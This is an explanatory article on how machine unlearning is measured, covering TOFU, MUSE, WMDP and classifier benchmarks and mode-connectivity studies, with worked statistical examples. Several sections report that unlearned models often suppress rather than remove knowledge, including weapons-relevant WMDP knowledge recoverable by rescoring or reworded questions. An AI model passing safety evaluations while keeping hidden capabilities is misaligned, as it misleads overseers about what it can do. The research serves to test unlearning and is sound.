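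TOFU measures how well a model keeps the knowledge it should retain with a score called model utility, the harmonic mean of nine numbers. These are three measures (the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio and ROUGE), each taken on three sets of questions (about the retained authors, real authors and general facts). One low number pulls a harmonic mean down much more than an ordinary average. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.1 give a harmonic mean of 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.72.

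ROUGE measures how many words two texts share. The version in TOFU, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If the right answer is "Her father was a florist" and the model writes "Her father was a baker", four of the five words match and the score is 0.8, although the only fact is wrong. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so wrong answers often get high scores this way.

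### Forget quality, worked by hand

TOFU's best-known score, forget quality, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference model. For every cutoff, the test compares the share of each model's ratios at or below it. The test statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a D at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

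Suppose there are only five questions, and the models have these truth ratios:

- Reference model: 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95, 1.10
- Unlearned model: 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, 1.00

Three of the unlearned model's five ratios are at or below a cutoff of 0.40, and none of the reference model's are. This is the largest difference at any cutoff, so D = 0.6. The ten ratios can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and 90 of them give a D of 0.6 or more. The p-value, which is the forget quality, is therefore 90/252, or about 0.36.

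By convention, only a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a difference, so this unlearned model passes easily. Yet on three of the five questions, it still assigns the right answer 2.5 to 5 times the probability of the wrong one. The high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, and with five questions it could hardly have detected one. If the same pattern held over 40 questions, the p-value would be about 0.0000005.

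The size of the forget set therefore strongly affects the score. A D of 0.2 gives a forget quality of 0.40 with 40 questions, but about 0.0000002 with 400. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on all three forget sets with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. One method, soft prompting, adds learned vectors to the input without changing the weights. Its forget quality fell from 0.266 on 40 questions to 0.006 on 200 and about 0.001 on 400. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the method breaking down on larger forget sets. But those p-values correspond to a D of about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, so the model's truth ratios moved slightly closer to the reference model's. The score fell because the test became much better at detecting the remaining difference.

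Small differences between high scores mean even less. With 40 questions, D can only be a multiple of 1/40, so forget quality can take only certain values. A D of 5/40 gives 0.919, and 6/40 gives 0.766. Gupta and colleagues report 0.919 for NPO and 0.765 for RMU, so the gap between the two methods corresponds to a difference in D of 1/40, or one question.

The test also assumes that the two sets of numbers are independent, but in TOFU both models answer the same questions, so their truth ratios tend to rise and fall together. This usually makes D smaller and the p-value higher. The test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so an unlearned model could remember half the facts that the reference model guesses, forget the other half, and still have a similar overall distribution.

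### MUSE and membership inference

MUSE has two versions. The forget set is a collection of BBC articles in News and the Harry Potter novels in Books. As in TOFU, researchers fine-tune a language model on both the forget set and the retain set, and a reference model on the retain set only.

MUSE measures memorization in two ways. For verbatim memorization, the model gets the start of a passage from the forget set, and ROUGE measures how closely its continuation matches the real one. For knowledge memorization, the model answers questions about the forget set. The two scores can differ, since a model may be unable to recite a chapter but still know what happens in it. Answers to the knowledge questions are usually about a word long, so shared sentence patterns inflate ROUGE less than in TOFU. MUSE measures utility with the same kind of questions about the retain set.

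The third part of MUSE tests privacy through membership inference, which means judging from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. MUSE uses the min-k% score for this. It rests on the idea that text a model has never seen usually contains a few very surprising words, while memorized text contains hardly any. To compute it:

1. Run the text through the model and record the probability that the model gave to each actual token, given the tokens before it.
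2. Take the logarithm of each probability.
3. Keep only the lowest k% of them, such as the lowest 20%.
4. Average those. A higher average suggests that the text was in the training data.

In a text of ten tokens with k = 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the logarithms are −1.61 and −2.30, and the score is their average, −1.96. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.002, the score is −5.41, and the text looks much less familiar.

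A single score is hard to interpret because some texts are easier to predict than others, so researchers compare the forget set with held-out texts of the same kind that no version of the model has seen. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen held-out text. Suppose three forget-set texts score −1, −2 and −4, and three held-out texts score −3, −5 and −6. The forget-set text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the scores separate the two groups no better than chance.

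PrivLeak compares the result with the same calculation on the reference model:

PrivLeak = 100 × (A_unlearned − A_reference) / A_reference

Here A is the share of pairs in which the held-out text looks more familiar, the reverse of the earlier count. In the example, A is 1/9, or 0.11, so if the reference model has A = 0.5, PrivLeak is −78. The ideal score is zero. A negative score means that the forget set still looks too familiar, and the original model is usually near −100. A positive score means that the forget set looks less familiar than text the model has never seen, which is also a leak, because an observer can tell what was deleted.

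PrivLeak is less stable than the other MUSE scores. Cheng and Amiri found that it could range from −100 to +100 along a path in weight space where the memorization scores hardly changed. Gupta and colleagues computed it for RMU on TOFU and got −30 on the smallest forget set, −10 on the middle one and +15 on the largest.

Membership inference also depends on the held-out texts. If they differ from the forget set in date or style, the AUC will partly measure that difference. For TOFU, Dorna and colleagues generated new held-out authors with the same GPT-4 version and prompts as the originals. Nobody can do that for text collected from the internet. Membership inference works poorly on ordinary pretraining data, because a model typically trains on each document about once among trillions of tokens. It works better on a small forget set that the model trained on several times in fine-tuning,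 so good results on TOFU or MUSE may not apply to a request to delete pretraining data.

### WMDP

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. *The WMDP Benchmark* also provided texts to forget and texts to retain for biology and cybersecurity. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes the questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Researchers run unlearning on an existing model and report its accuracy on WMDP and on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The goal is to lower WMDP accuracy to 25%, the score expected from guessing, without lowering MMLU accuracy.

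Accuracy overstates how much knowledge a model retains, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share s of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/4, so an accuracy of 40% corresponds to being able to answer only 20%. A model that guesses on all 1,987 cybersecurity questions has a 95% chance of scoring between about 23% and 27%. A score well below that range suggests that the model still contains information identifying the right answers, since it could not otherwise avoid them so consistently.

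A model can score 25% for several reasons. One that always picks option A will score about 25%, whatever it knows, if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested publicly available models that had gone through unlearning for the cybersecurity questions. Some scored close to 25% when they had to pick a letter. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. These figures come from an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

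Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Changing the scoring showed that the usual test missed something, and their article also reports evidence from inside the models. The output scores alone leave some doubt, because some right answers may read more naturally than the wrong ones, and a model with no training in cybersecurity might also rank them first. A retrained model would show how often that happens, but WMDP doesn't have one.

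### Classifier tests

MU-Bench collects classification tasks for unlearning. Cheng and Amiri used three of them: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, identifying interactions between drugs in biomedical text, and judging whether a statement is true of a pair of photographs. The forget sets are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% or 10% of the training data. The main scores are accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and a held-out test set.

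A model retrained without the forgotten photographs still recognizes many of them, so lower accuracy on the forget set is better only down to the retrained model's accuracy. If the forget set is a random sample, that is roughly the accuracy on the test set. If accuracy falls further, an observer could start to identify the deleted photographs by the model's errors. Cheng and Amiri nevertheless follow the common practice of listing lower forget-set accuracy as better.

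When the task is to forget a whole class, the right target is 0% accuracy on that class. Researchers often run this test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). A model retrained without any airplanes never learns to give the label "airplane", so it gets every airplane wrong. But a model can also reach 0% without unlearning anything. The last layer computes a score for each class, and lowering one constant in that layer can stop the model from ever choosing "airplane" while leaving the features that recognize wings and fuselages intact. Accuracy on the other classes will stay the same or rise slightly, because the model no longer mistakes other images for airplanes.

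ZRF, short for zero retrain forgetting, is a score meant to work without a retrained model. It comes from the research on bad teaching and compares the unlearned model with the incompetent teacher, a random network:

ZRF = 1 − (average over the forget set of JS(unlearned model, random network))

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two output distributions from the midpoint between them. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no overlap. A ZRF of 1 therefore means the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set match those of an untrained network.

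A retrained model would often score poorly on this test. Suppose it was not trained on a particular airplane photograph but, having learned from other airplanes, gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine classes. If the random network gives every class 10%, ZRF for that photograph is only 0.47. A model that also gives every class 10% gets a perfect score, even though its predictions are very different from the retrained model's. Cheng and Amiri describe ZRF as comparing the unlearned model with the original model rather than with a random network, so ZRF figures from different studies may not be comparable.

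### With and without a retrained model

| Test | What the model should forget | Forget set | Retrained reference | Usual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | 40, 200 or 400 questions | Yes | Forget quality, truth ratio, model utility |
| MUSE | News articles or novels | A fixed collection of each | Yes | Verbatim and knowledge memorization, PrivLeak |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for weapons | No complete list, only sample texts | No | Accuracy on WMDP and MMLU |
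| MU-Bench | Chosen training examples | 2% to 10% of the data | Possible for small models | Forget, retain and test accuracy, ZRF |
| Class forgetting | Every image of a class | 10% of CIFAR-10, 0.5% of Tiny-ImageNet | Yes, at low cost | Forget, retain and test accuracy |

The reference models in TOFU and MUSE start from the same pretrained language model as the original and are fine-tuned without the forget set, rather than retrained from scratch. They therefore show how a model behaves without something it learned in a short final stage of training. Neither benchmark tests deleting a document from the middle of pretraining, which could be harder or easier.

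Without a reference model, researchers can't compute forget quality or PrivLeak, or know what the right score would be. WMDP's target is 25% accuracy, but a model that had never read about hacking would still know something about programming and networks, and might well score higher. Pushing a model down to 25% could therefore remove more than it learned from the forget set. That may be acceptable for safety, since the purpose is to make the model unhelpful to an attacker. But WMDP scores can't distinguish too much forgetting from the right amount, except when the excess also lowers the model's MMLU score.

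### Testing the metrics

Dorna and colleagues put TOFU, MUSE and WMDP into one software package, OpenUnlearning, so that researchers could run every method with every metric. Before that, RMU existed only for WMDP, and the TOFU and MUSE versions of NPO used different formulas. The package had nine unlearning methods in June 2025 and 13 by the time NeurIPS published the work later that year. Dorna and colleagues also released more than 450 trained models. Gupta and colleagues used the package in 2026, as did Cheng and Amiri.

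They used it to test 12 of the metrics on Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% forget set. The first test, faithfulness, measured whether a metric separates models trained on the facts in the forget set from models that weren't. They trained 30 models of each kind. Some of the first kind were trained on paraphrased answers or on biographies containing the facts. Some of the second kind were trained on false answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities, so a metric couldn't score well just by detecting the format. The score is an AUC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

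Two further tests measured how robust the metrics were, using about 400 unlearned models. In one, the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, which adds no information about the forget set. A metric lost points if it indicated more knowledge afterwards. In the other, a relearning test, they trained both the unlearned model and a retrained one for one pass through the forget set. If a metric rose by 0.4 for the unlearned model and 0.2 for the retrained one, it scored 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because it had apparently missed knowledge that was still in the unlearned model. The researchers excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that never counted as unlearned under the metric.

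| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to rounding | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Min-k% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest correctly. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Exact memorization came second. It is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given all the earlier ones. The membership scores, including min-k%, distinguished trained from untrained models well but changed easily when the researchers rounded the weights. Dorna and colleagues therefore advise against relying on them alone.

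The faithfulness test is easier than judging whether unlearning worked, because each of its 60 models had either learned the facts or never learned them, and none had gone through unlearning. The truth ratio's score of 0.95 shows that it can distinguish models that know the facts from models that don't, but the test didn't check whether it can distinguish models that lack the facts from models that suppress them. Its relearning score of 0.43 suggests that it often can't. Forget quality, which is based on the truth ratio, was not among the 12 metrics.

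Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods, trying 27 settings for each. They ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of three scores: how much the model had forgotten, how closely its membership scores matched a retrained model's, and its utility. SimNPO came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU with 0.52, and GradDiff came last with 0.009. Without the membership comparison, GradDiff rose to first with 0.87 and SimNPO fell to sixth with 0.49.

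GradDiff can come first in the second ranking because that ranking doesn't penalize forgetting too much. GradDiff's forgetting score was 0.97, while the retrained model's was 0.31. The second formula would give the retrained model about 0.47, lower than six of the eight methods. The retrained model is the standard of comparison, so the second ranking must measure something other than how close a method comes to it.

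The first ranking is also biased, because the researchers chose settings by forgetting and utility alone. They didn't use the membership scores because those require a retrained model, which a company deleting real data wouldn't have. This favored settings that forget too much, which lowers the membership score. NPO got only 0.06 for membership in this comparison. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, which used the same package and the same 10% forget set on a larger model, NPO had a PrivLeak of 7.85, fairly close to the ideal of zero. A method's rank therefore depends partly on who tuned it and what they tuned it for.

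### Reworded questions

TOFU, MUSE and WMDP all use a fixed list of questions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, points out that a determined attacker would search for wording that elicits the supposedly forgotten knowledge, and that no standard test reliably separates suppression from real forgetting. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which even simple, harmless paraphrases raised an unlearned model's scores tenfold.

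Gupta and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, used TOFU to measure the effect of rewording questions. They tested the four methods that change a model's weights. Another language model reworded the 40 questions of the smallest forget set in eight ways, trying again when an attempt failed. A third model then scored how much of the right answer each response contained, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) brought the work to a wider audience in November.

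| Method | Forget quality | Share of answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

AltPO is related to NPO but also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. By this measure, the best of the four methods lowered recovery by less than 15 percentage points, although three of the four had a forget quality above 0.91. The kind of rewording mattered more than the choice among NPO, SimNPO and AltPO. With AltPO, the least effective kind recovered 45% of the answers and the two most effective kinds recovered 90%. The averages for the three methods differed by only about eight responses out of 320.

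These figures probably overstate how much knowledge the models retained. The researchers checked ten of the judge's decisions by hand and found seven correct. In two of the three errors, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a recovery. One of these answers got the jobs of both of an author's parents wrong but still scored 0.74 because the sentence followed the pattern of the right answer. The judge's scores agreed closely with ROUGE (a correlation of 0.92), but ROUGE also gives credit to wrong answers that are worded like the right one.

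Some of the right answers are also easy to guess. The study's main example of a recovered fact is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and one of the hand-checked recoveries is that he is male. A model with no training data about him could get both right. Putting the same reworded questions to a model retrained without the two authors would show how often this happens. TOFU provides such a model, and forget quality already depends on it, but Gupta and colleagues report no recovery rate for it. A rate of 20% would mean that most of what they recovered was real remaining knowledge, while a rate of 65% would mean that very little of it was.

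The models' successes don't seem to come from guessing alone. If they did, the models should have succeeded on the same easy questions with every unlearning method, but the scores for one method hardly predicted those for another, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. Each method may leave different facts recoverable, though errors by the judge would also weaken the correlations.

The researchers also translated the 40 questions into seven languages without otherwise rewording them, and only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks. This result is hard to interpret because it relied on ROUGE, which could miss a correct answer in another script, and none of the responses in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese counted as a leak.

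*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests facts from real encyclopedias and finds that a model can often infer a deleted fact from related facts it still knows, even when it holds those with low confidence. Asking only about the deleted fact would not reveal this. A stress test can also fail by supplying the information it is meant to detect. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that evaluators add as little information as possible, whether through their questions or through further training. *Suppression is not Deletion*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combines six kinds of test for models that write computer code. They start with direct questions and end with tests of each layer's activations, where the result no longer depends on a fixed list of questions.

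## Low-loss paths between original, unlearned and retrained models

Benchmarks score one network at a time, but researchers can also compare two networks by mixing their weights in varying proportions and testing the mixtures. Two networks are mode-connected (a "mode" here is a low point of the loss) if a path through weight space joins them and every network along it does about as well as the two at the ends. A barrier is a stretch of a path where the networks do worse than those at the ends. Cheng and Amiri first applied mode connectivity to unlearning in April 2025, using TOFU and classifiers, and by July 2026 they had extended the study to MUSE and WMDP.

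### Straight and curved paths

A toy network with only two weights, x and y, shows why the shape of the path matters. Let its loss be

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)²

The loss is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin and positive everywhere else. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are on opposite sides of the circle, so they are equally good models. The simplest path between two models θ₁ and θ₂ is a straight line:

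θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. In the toy network, the line consists of the points (2t − 1, 0), and the loss on it is 16t²(1 − t)². This climbs from 0 to a peak of 1 at the halfway point, then falls back to 0.

A quadratic path, or quadratic Bézier curve, has a third set of weights, the control point θ₁₂, which pulls the path toward itself:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

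With the control point at (0, 2), the path consists of the points (2t − 1, 4t(1 − t)). Halfway along, it reaches (0, 1), where the loss is zero. It cuts slightly inside the circle on either side of this point, but the loss never exceeds 0.0625. So the two models lie in the same curved valley, even though there is a high barrier on the straight line between them.

*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) reports the same pattern in a deep image classifier, ResNet-164. The loss was high on the straight line between two trained networks but almost constant along a quadratic curve.

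To find such a curve, researchers keep the two ends fixed and train only the control point. At each step, they draw a random t, compute the loss of the network at that point on the curve, and move the control point against the gradient. By the chain rule, this gradient is 2t(1 − t) times the network's ordinary gradient at t, so the middle of the path has the most influence. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) starts the control point halfway between the two models, so that the curve begins as a straight line. This made training more stable than a random start. The training lowers the average loss along the path, not the peak loss. In the toy network, the control point would settle near (0, 2.12).

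### Measuring a barrier

Cheng and Amiri use two measures. If f is a score for which higher is worse, such as the loss, then

maximum barrier = max over t of f(θ(t)) − max{f(θ₁), f(θ₂)}

mean barrier = ∫₀¹ max( f(θ(t)) − max{f(θ₁), f(θ₂)}, 0 ) dt

The maximum barrier is the highest rise above the worse of the two ends, and the mean barrier is the average rise over the whole path. For the toy network, the maximum and mean barriers are 1 and 0.53 on the straight line, and 0.0625 and 0.025 on the curve.

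The choice of baseline matters when the two ends of a path differ in quality. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) subtract the average error of the two ends, while Cheng and Amiri subtract the error of the worse end. If the error rises steadily from 10% at one end to 20% at the other, the barrier is 5 points by the first measure and zero by the second. Frankle and colleagues compared equally trained networks, so the choice made little difference. In unlearning, one end may be a model that has forgotten very little, and almost any path will look smooth when measured against such a poor end.

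Unlearning also requires the path to meet two conditions at once. For every t, Cheng and Amiri ask for

L_retain(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t) · L_retain(θ₁) + t · L_retain(θ₂)

L_forget(θ(t)) ≥ (1 − t) · L_forget(θ₁) + t · L_forget(θ₂)

Along a path between two unlearned models, the retain loss must stay low and the forget loss must stay high. A barrier on the forget set is therefore a drop in the loss, where a mixture of the two models has recovered material that both had lost.

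### Paths between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri tested GA, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU on language models, and GA, random labeling, bad teaching and saliency unlearning on three classification tasks. The two networks at the ends of each path came from the same original model but differed in random seed, unlearning method, optimizer, or whether the examples came in a planned order (curriculum learning). The researchers measured the usual benchmark scores, instead of the two losses, for 16 evenly spaced networks on each path.

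Most paths between runs with different seeds were smooth. On MUSE, the NPO and SimNPO paths connected models that had unlearned well and kept their utility. Some GA, GradDiff and RMU paths were also smooth, but they connected models that had unlearned badly. A smooth path therefore indicates consistent quality, but whether that quality is good needs a separate test. On TOFU, the paths for GA, GradDiff and NPO were almost flat. For random labeling, forget quality in the middle of the path fell with the 1% forget set, barely changed with the 5% set and rose with the 10% set.

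In the classifiers, random labeling and saliency unlearning gave similar results, as expected, since they use the same loss. Networks in the middle of their paths recognized more of the forget set than those at the ends, especially on straight lines. Bad teaching gave smooth straight lines, but the search for a quadratic path found nothing useful. A straight line is a quadratic path with its control point at the midpoint, so a good quadratic path existed and the search missed it. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that two models are disconnected.

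Barriers shrank as the model or the forget set grew. The figures below average over several forget-set scores.

| Model size | Maximum barrier: forget set of 1%, 5%, 10% | Mean barrier: forget set of 1%, 5%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 18.1, 8.2, 2.9 | 4.1, 0.9, 0.3 |
| 3B | 9.6, 5.9, 1.7 | 3.0, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 8B | 7.5, 3.0, 0.0 | 2.8, 0.8, 0.0 |

Model sizes are in billions of weights. Cheng and Amiri add that the smoother paths came with worse unlearning. This may be partly because of how they measure barriers. If the networks at both ends of a path still recall much of the forget set, the networks between them have little room to do worse. The 0.0 for the largest model and forget set could then mean that there was little forgetting to undo.

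Cheng and Amiri also propose smoothness as a measure of how hard a forget set is to unlearn. They compared two forget sets that an earlier study had ranked as hard and easy by tracing circuits, small groups of components that produce a behavior. The maximum barrier was 18.5 for the hard set and 10.3 for the easy one, which fits the proposal. However, the ordinary 1% forget set had a maximum barrier of 18.1, close to that of the hard set, although their mean barriers differed more (4.1 for the ordinary set and 6.3 for the hard one). Cheng and Amiri conclude that removing more knowledge from larger models is harder, but those cases had the lowest barriers, which counts against the proposal. Smoothness might still help to rank forget sets of the same size on the same model, but only one pair of sets supports this.

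#### Mixed training procedures

Changing how the unlearning runs were trained had a larger effect than changing the seed. First-order optimizers use only the gradient of the loss, while second-order optimizers also use its curvature.

| The two ends | Maximum barrier | Mean barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Both with a curriculum | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Both with a second-order optimizer | 1.2 | 0.2 |
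| One with a curriculum, one without | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| One first-order, one second-order | 8.1 | 1.8 |

Cheng and Amiri conclude that the mixed pairs probably ended up in separate basins (low regions of the loss). The comparison within this table supports that conclusion, since barriers were low whenever both models came from the same procedure. But changing only the seed produced a barrier of 18.1 in the smallest model with the smallest forget set, so 8.8 is within the range that seeds can produce in less favorable cases.

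Work on ordinary training also gives reason to doubt that the basins are separate. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 language models with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which gave the weight matrices visibly different singular values (measures of how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions). There was a substantial barrier, or rise in loss, on the straight line between the AdamW and Muon models, but the researchers found other paths where the loss stayed low and the singular values changed smoothly from one pattern to the other. They also constructed a small two-layer network in which the two optimizers reach solutions that no zero-loss path can connect. So different optimizers can leave models in separate basins, but a barrier on one path doesn't show that they have.

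#### Smooth for one score, rough for another

The path between two RMU models on MUSE's news articles was fairly smooth for verbatim recall, knowledge of the articles and knowledge of the retain set. But PrivLeak, the membership-inference score, varied between −100 and +100 along the path. If the retrained model scores at chance, an observer could identify the deleted articles perfectly at either extreme.

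Cheng and Amiri take this to mean that some models on the path are much more vulnerable to attack than others nearby. It is also a reason to be careful with the score. Small changes in the weights change a text's probabilities gradually, so a path that crosses from −100 to +100 must pass close to zero, the ideal value. Someone who picked a model at that point would report almost perfect privacy, even though its recall and knowledge would be nearly the same as its neighbors'.

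In their other example, bad teaching on the drug-interaction task, accuracy stayed stable along the path on the forget set but varied substantially on the retain and test sets. Cheng and Amiri say these models share a basin, although the path seems to violate their own condition on the retain set.

### From the original model to the unlearned one

Mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions shows how behavior changes along the straight line between them. On MUSE, Cheng and Amiri found that the mixed models stayed close to the original for much of the way, then forgot quite suddenly, with verbatim recall falling before knowledge. On TOFU, ROUGE improved earlier and more smoothly than forget quality. Cheng and Amiri call this pattern "first suppress, then unlearn" because the model stops reciting the text while retaining much of its content, which it loses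 later.

Losing verbatim recall before short answers would fit the concern that unlearning often only suppresses knowledge, but the scoring alone could produce the same order. Reciting a passage requires many correct words in a row, and one wrong word can change the rest of the continuation. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the probability of getting 50 in a row is about 0.61. If the probability per token drops to 0.9, it is about 0.005. The probability of a correct one-token answer would fall only from 0.99 to 0.9. Verbatim recall would therefore fall first even if every memory weakened at the same rate.

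Forget quality has the opposite bias because it is a p-value. Suppose the gap D between the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios shrinks steadily from 0.5 to 0 along the line. With 400 questions, the p-value stays below 0.05 until D is about 0.096, four-fifths of the way along. A gradual change inside the model would then look like a sudden one near the end. Testing whether suppression comes first would require equally sensitive scores for recall and knowledge.

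The line is also not the route that training took. Unlearning may have followed a curve, and the mixtures on the line may never have existed during training. Saved checkpoints from the unlearning run would show the order in which the model changed.

### What a path can show about mechanisms

Cheng and Amiri also use straight lines to judge whether two models work the same way. They cite *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) for the claim that linearly connected models share internal mechanisms. That paper's main claim is instead that two models must have different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of neurons. Lubana and colleagues call this a conjecture. They show it for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and support it with experiments on larger networks.

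Lubana and colleagues define mechanisms by behavior on altered inputs. Two models are mechanistically similar if the same changes to an input leave their performance unaffected. In one experiment, the researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the box's position indicated the correct class. A network trained on these images relied on the box, while one trained without boxes ignored it. The researchers could connect the two networks by quadratic paths that kept accuracy high, but not by a straight line, even after reordering the neurons. They also show that with enough weights, some low-loss path always exists between two models that fit the same data, whatever their mechanisms. Cheng and Amiri's smooth curves are therefore weak evidence of mechanistic similarity, and only their straight-line results help much in judging it.

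Even a straight path with no rise in loss does not prove that two models use the same mechanism. Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes an object's shape and x₂ its background, and both always equal y in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the shape, and (0, 1) use only the background. Every mixture (1 − t, t) also predicts perfectly, so there is no barrier between them. But changing the background changes only the second model's prediction. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases but consider them mainly theoretical. In their experiments, the fine-tuned networks that stayed linearly connected to the original did respond similarly to altered images. Linear connectivity therefore makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but confirming it requires testing the models on altered inputs, whereas Cheng and Amiri infer similarity from the paths alone.

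The box experiments also show how little fine-tuning can change. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with boxes in 60% of the images, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without them. It classified 75.7% of box-free test images correctly, but when the researchers swapped the photograph and left the box in place, the network still predicted the box's class 83.4% of the time. Their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), creates a barrier on the line back to the original model and pulls the representations of images with and without boxes together. CBFT reduced the 83.4% to 8.75%, about the level of guessing, with 74.1% accuracy on box-free images. It is also one of the methods that Siddiqui and colleagues use for unlearning, and they ask whether a barrier to the original model predicts less recovery after further training.

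#### Comparing unlearning methods

On the forget set, the straight lines from the GA model to every other method's model were smooth, and Cheng and Amiri conclude that all the methods handle forget-set examples by similar mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that GA without a retain loss damages the model so badly that it can hardly recall anything. If one model writes gibberish and the other has forgotten the articles, the models on the line between them will probably score near zero too, whatever mechanisms are involved. The lines were not smooth on the retain set, where GA's damage shows.

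NPO and SimNPO were very similar in retained knowledge but differed in forgotten knowledge and in extraction strength. This fits their objectives, since the two usually share a retain loss but SimNPO pushes harder on short and well-memorized answers. Both differed clearly from GradDiff. This evidence is stronger than the evidence from GA's smooth lines, because Lubana and colleagues support inferring a difference in mechanism from a missing connection.

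### Would two retrained models connect?

On TOFU, Cheng and Amiri found that only NPO produced a model smoothly connected to the retrained model by a straight line in weight space. For the other methods, the forgetting scores showed barriers along this line, even when the models at its two ends had similar utility. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most approximate methods reach acceptable results by different mechanisms than retraining does.

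That conclusion depends on how two retrained models would compare. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from identical random weights, changing only the order of the data and the random changes made to each image. Along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights, the error rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, whose error rose by less than a percentage point. If two retrained classifiers aren't linearly connected, then even a perfect unlearned model probably wouldn't be linearly connected to a retrained one.

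Frankle and colleagues found no barrier, which they defined as one of less than two points, when they trained a single network for long enough before splitting it into copies. ResNet-20 needed 3% of its training before the split, and VGG-16 needed 1.5%. On ImageNet, the larger ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 needed 20% and 16%. Unlearning runs split from a fully trained model, so it is not surprising that runs with different seeds often connect.

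TOFU is between these two cases. Its retrained model starts from the same pretrained language model as the original, and the two diverge when fine-tuning begins. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found much smaller barriers between image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights than between models trained from random weights. Starting both models from the same random weights made the barriers only slightly smaller, so pretraining accounted for most of the difference.

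A low-loss path between models is still not guaranteed. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found large barriers between some text classifiers fine-tuned on the same task. The models formed clusters that generalized to new sentences in different ways, and models were linearly connected only to others in their own cluster. Two fine-tuning runs on the retain set could fall into different clusters.

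Cheng and Amiri do not report a control that measures loss along a straight line between two TOFU models retrained with different seeds. If loss reliably stays low between such models, the barriers for GradDiff, RMU and the others are good evidence that those methods differ from retraining. Otherwise, the barriers provide little evidence about unlearning.

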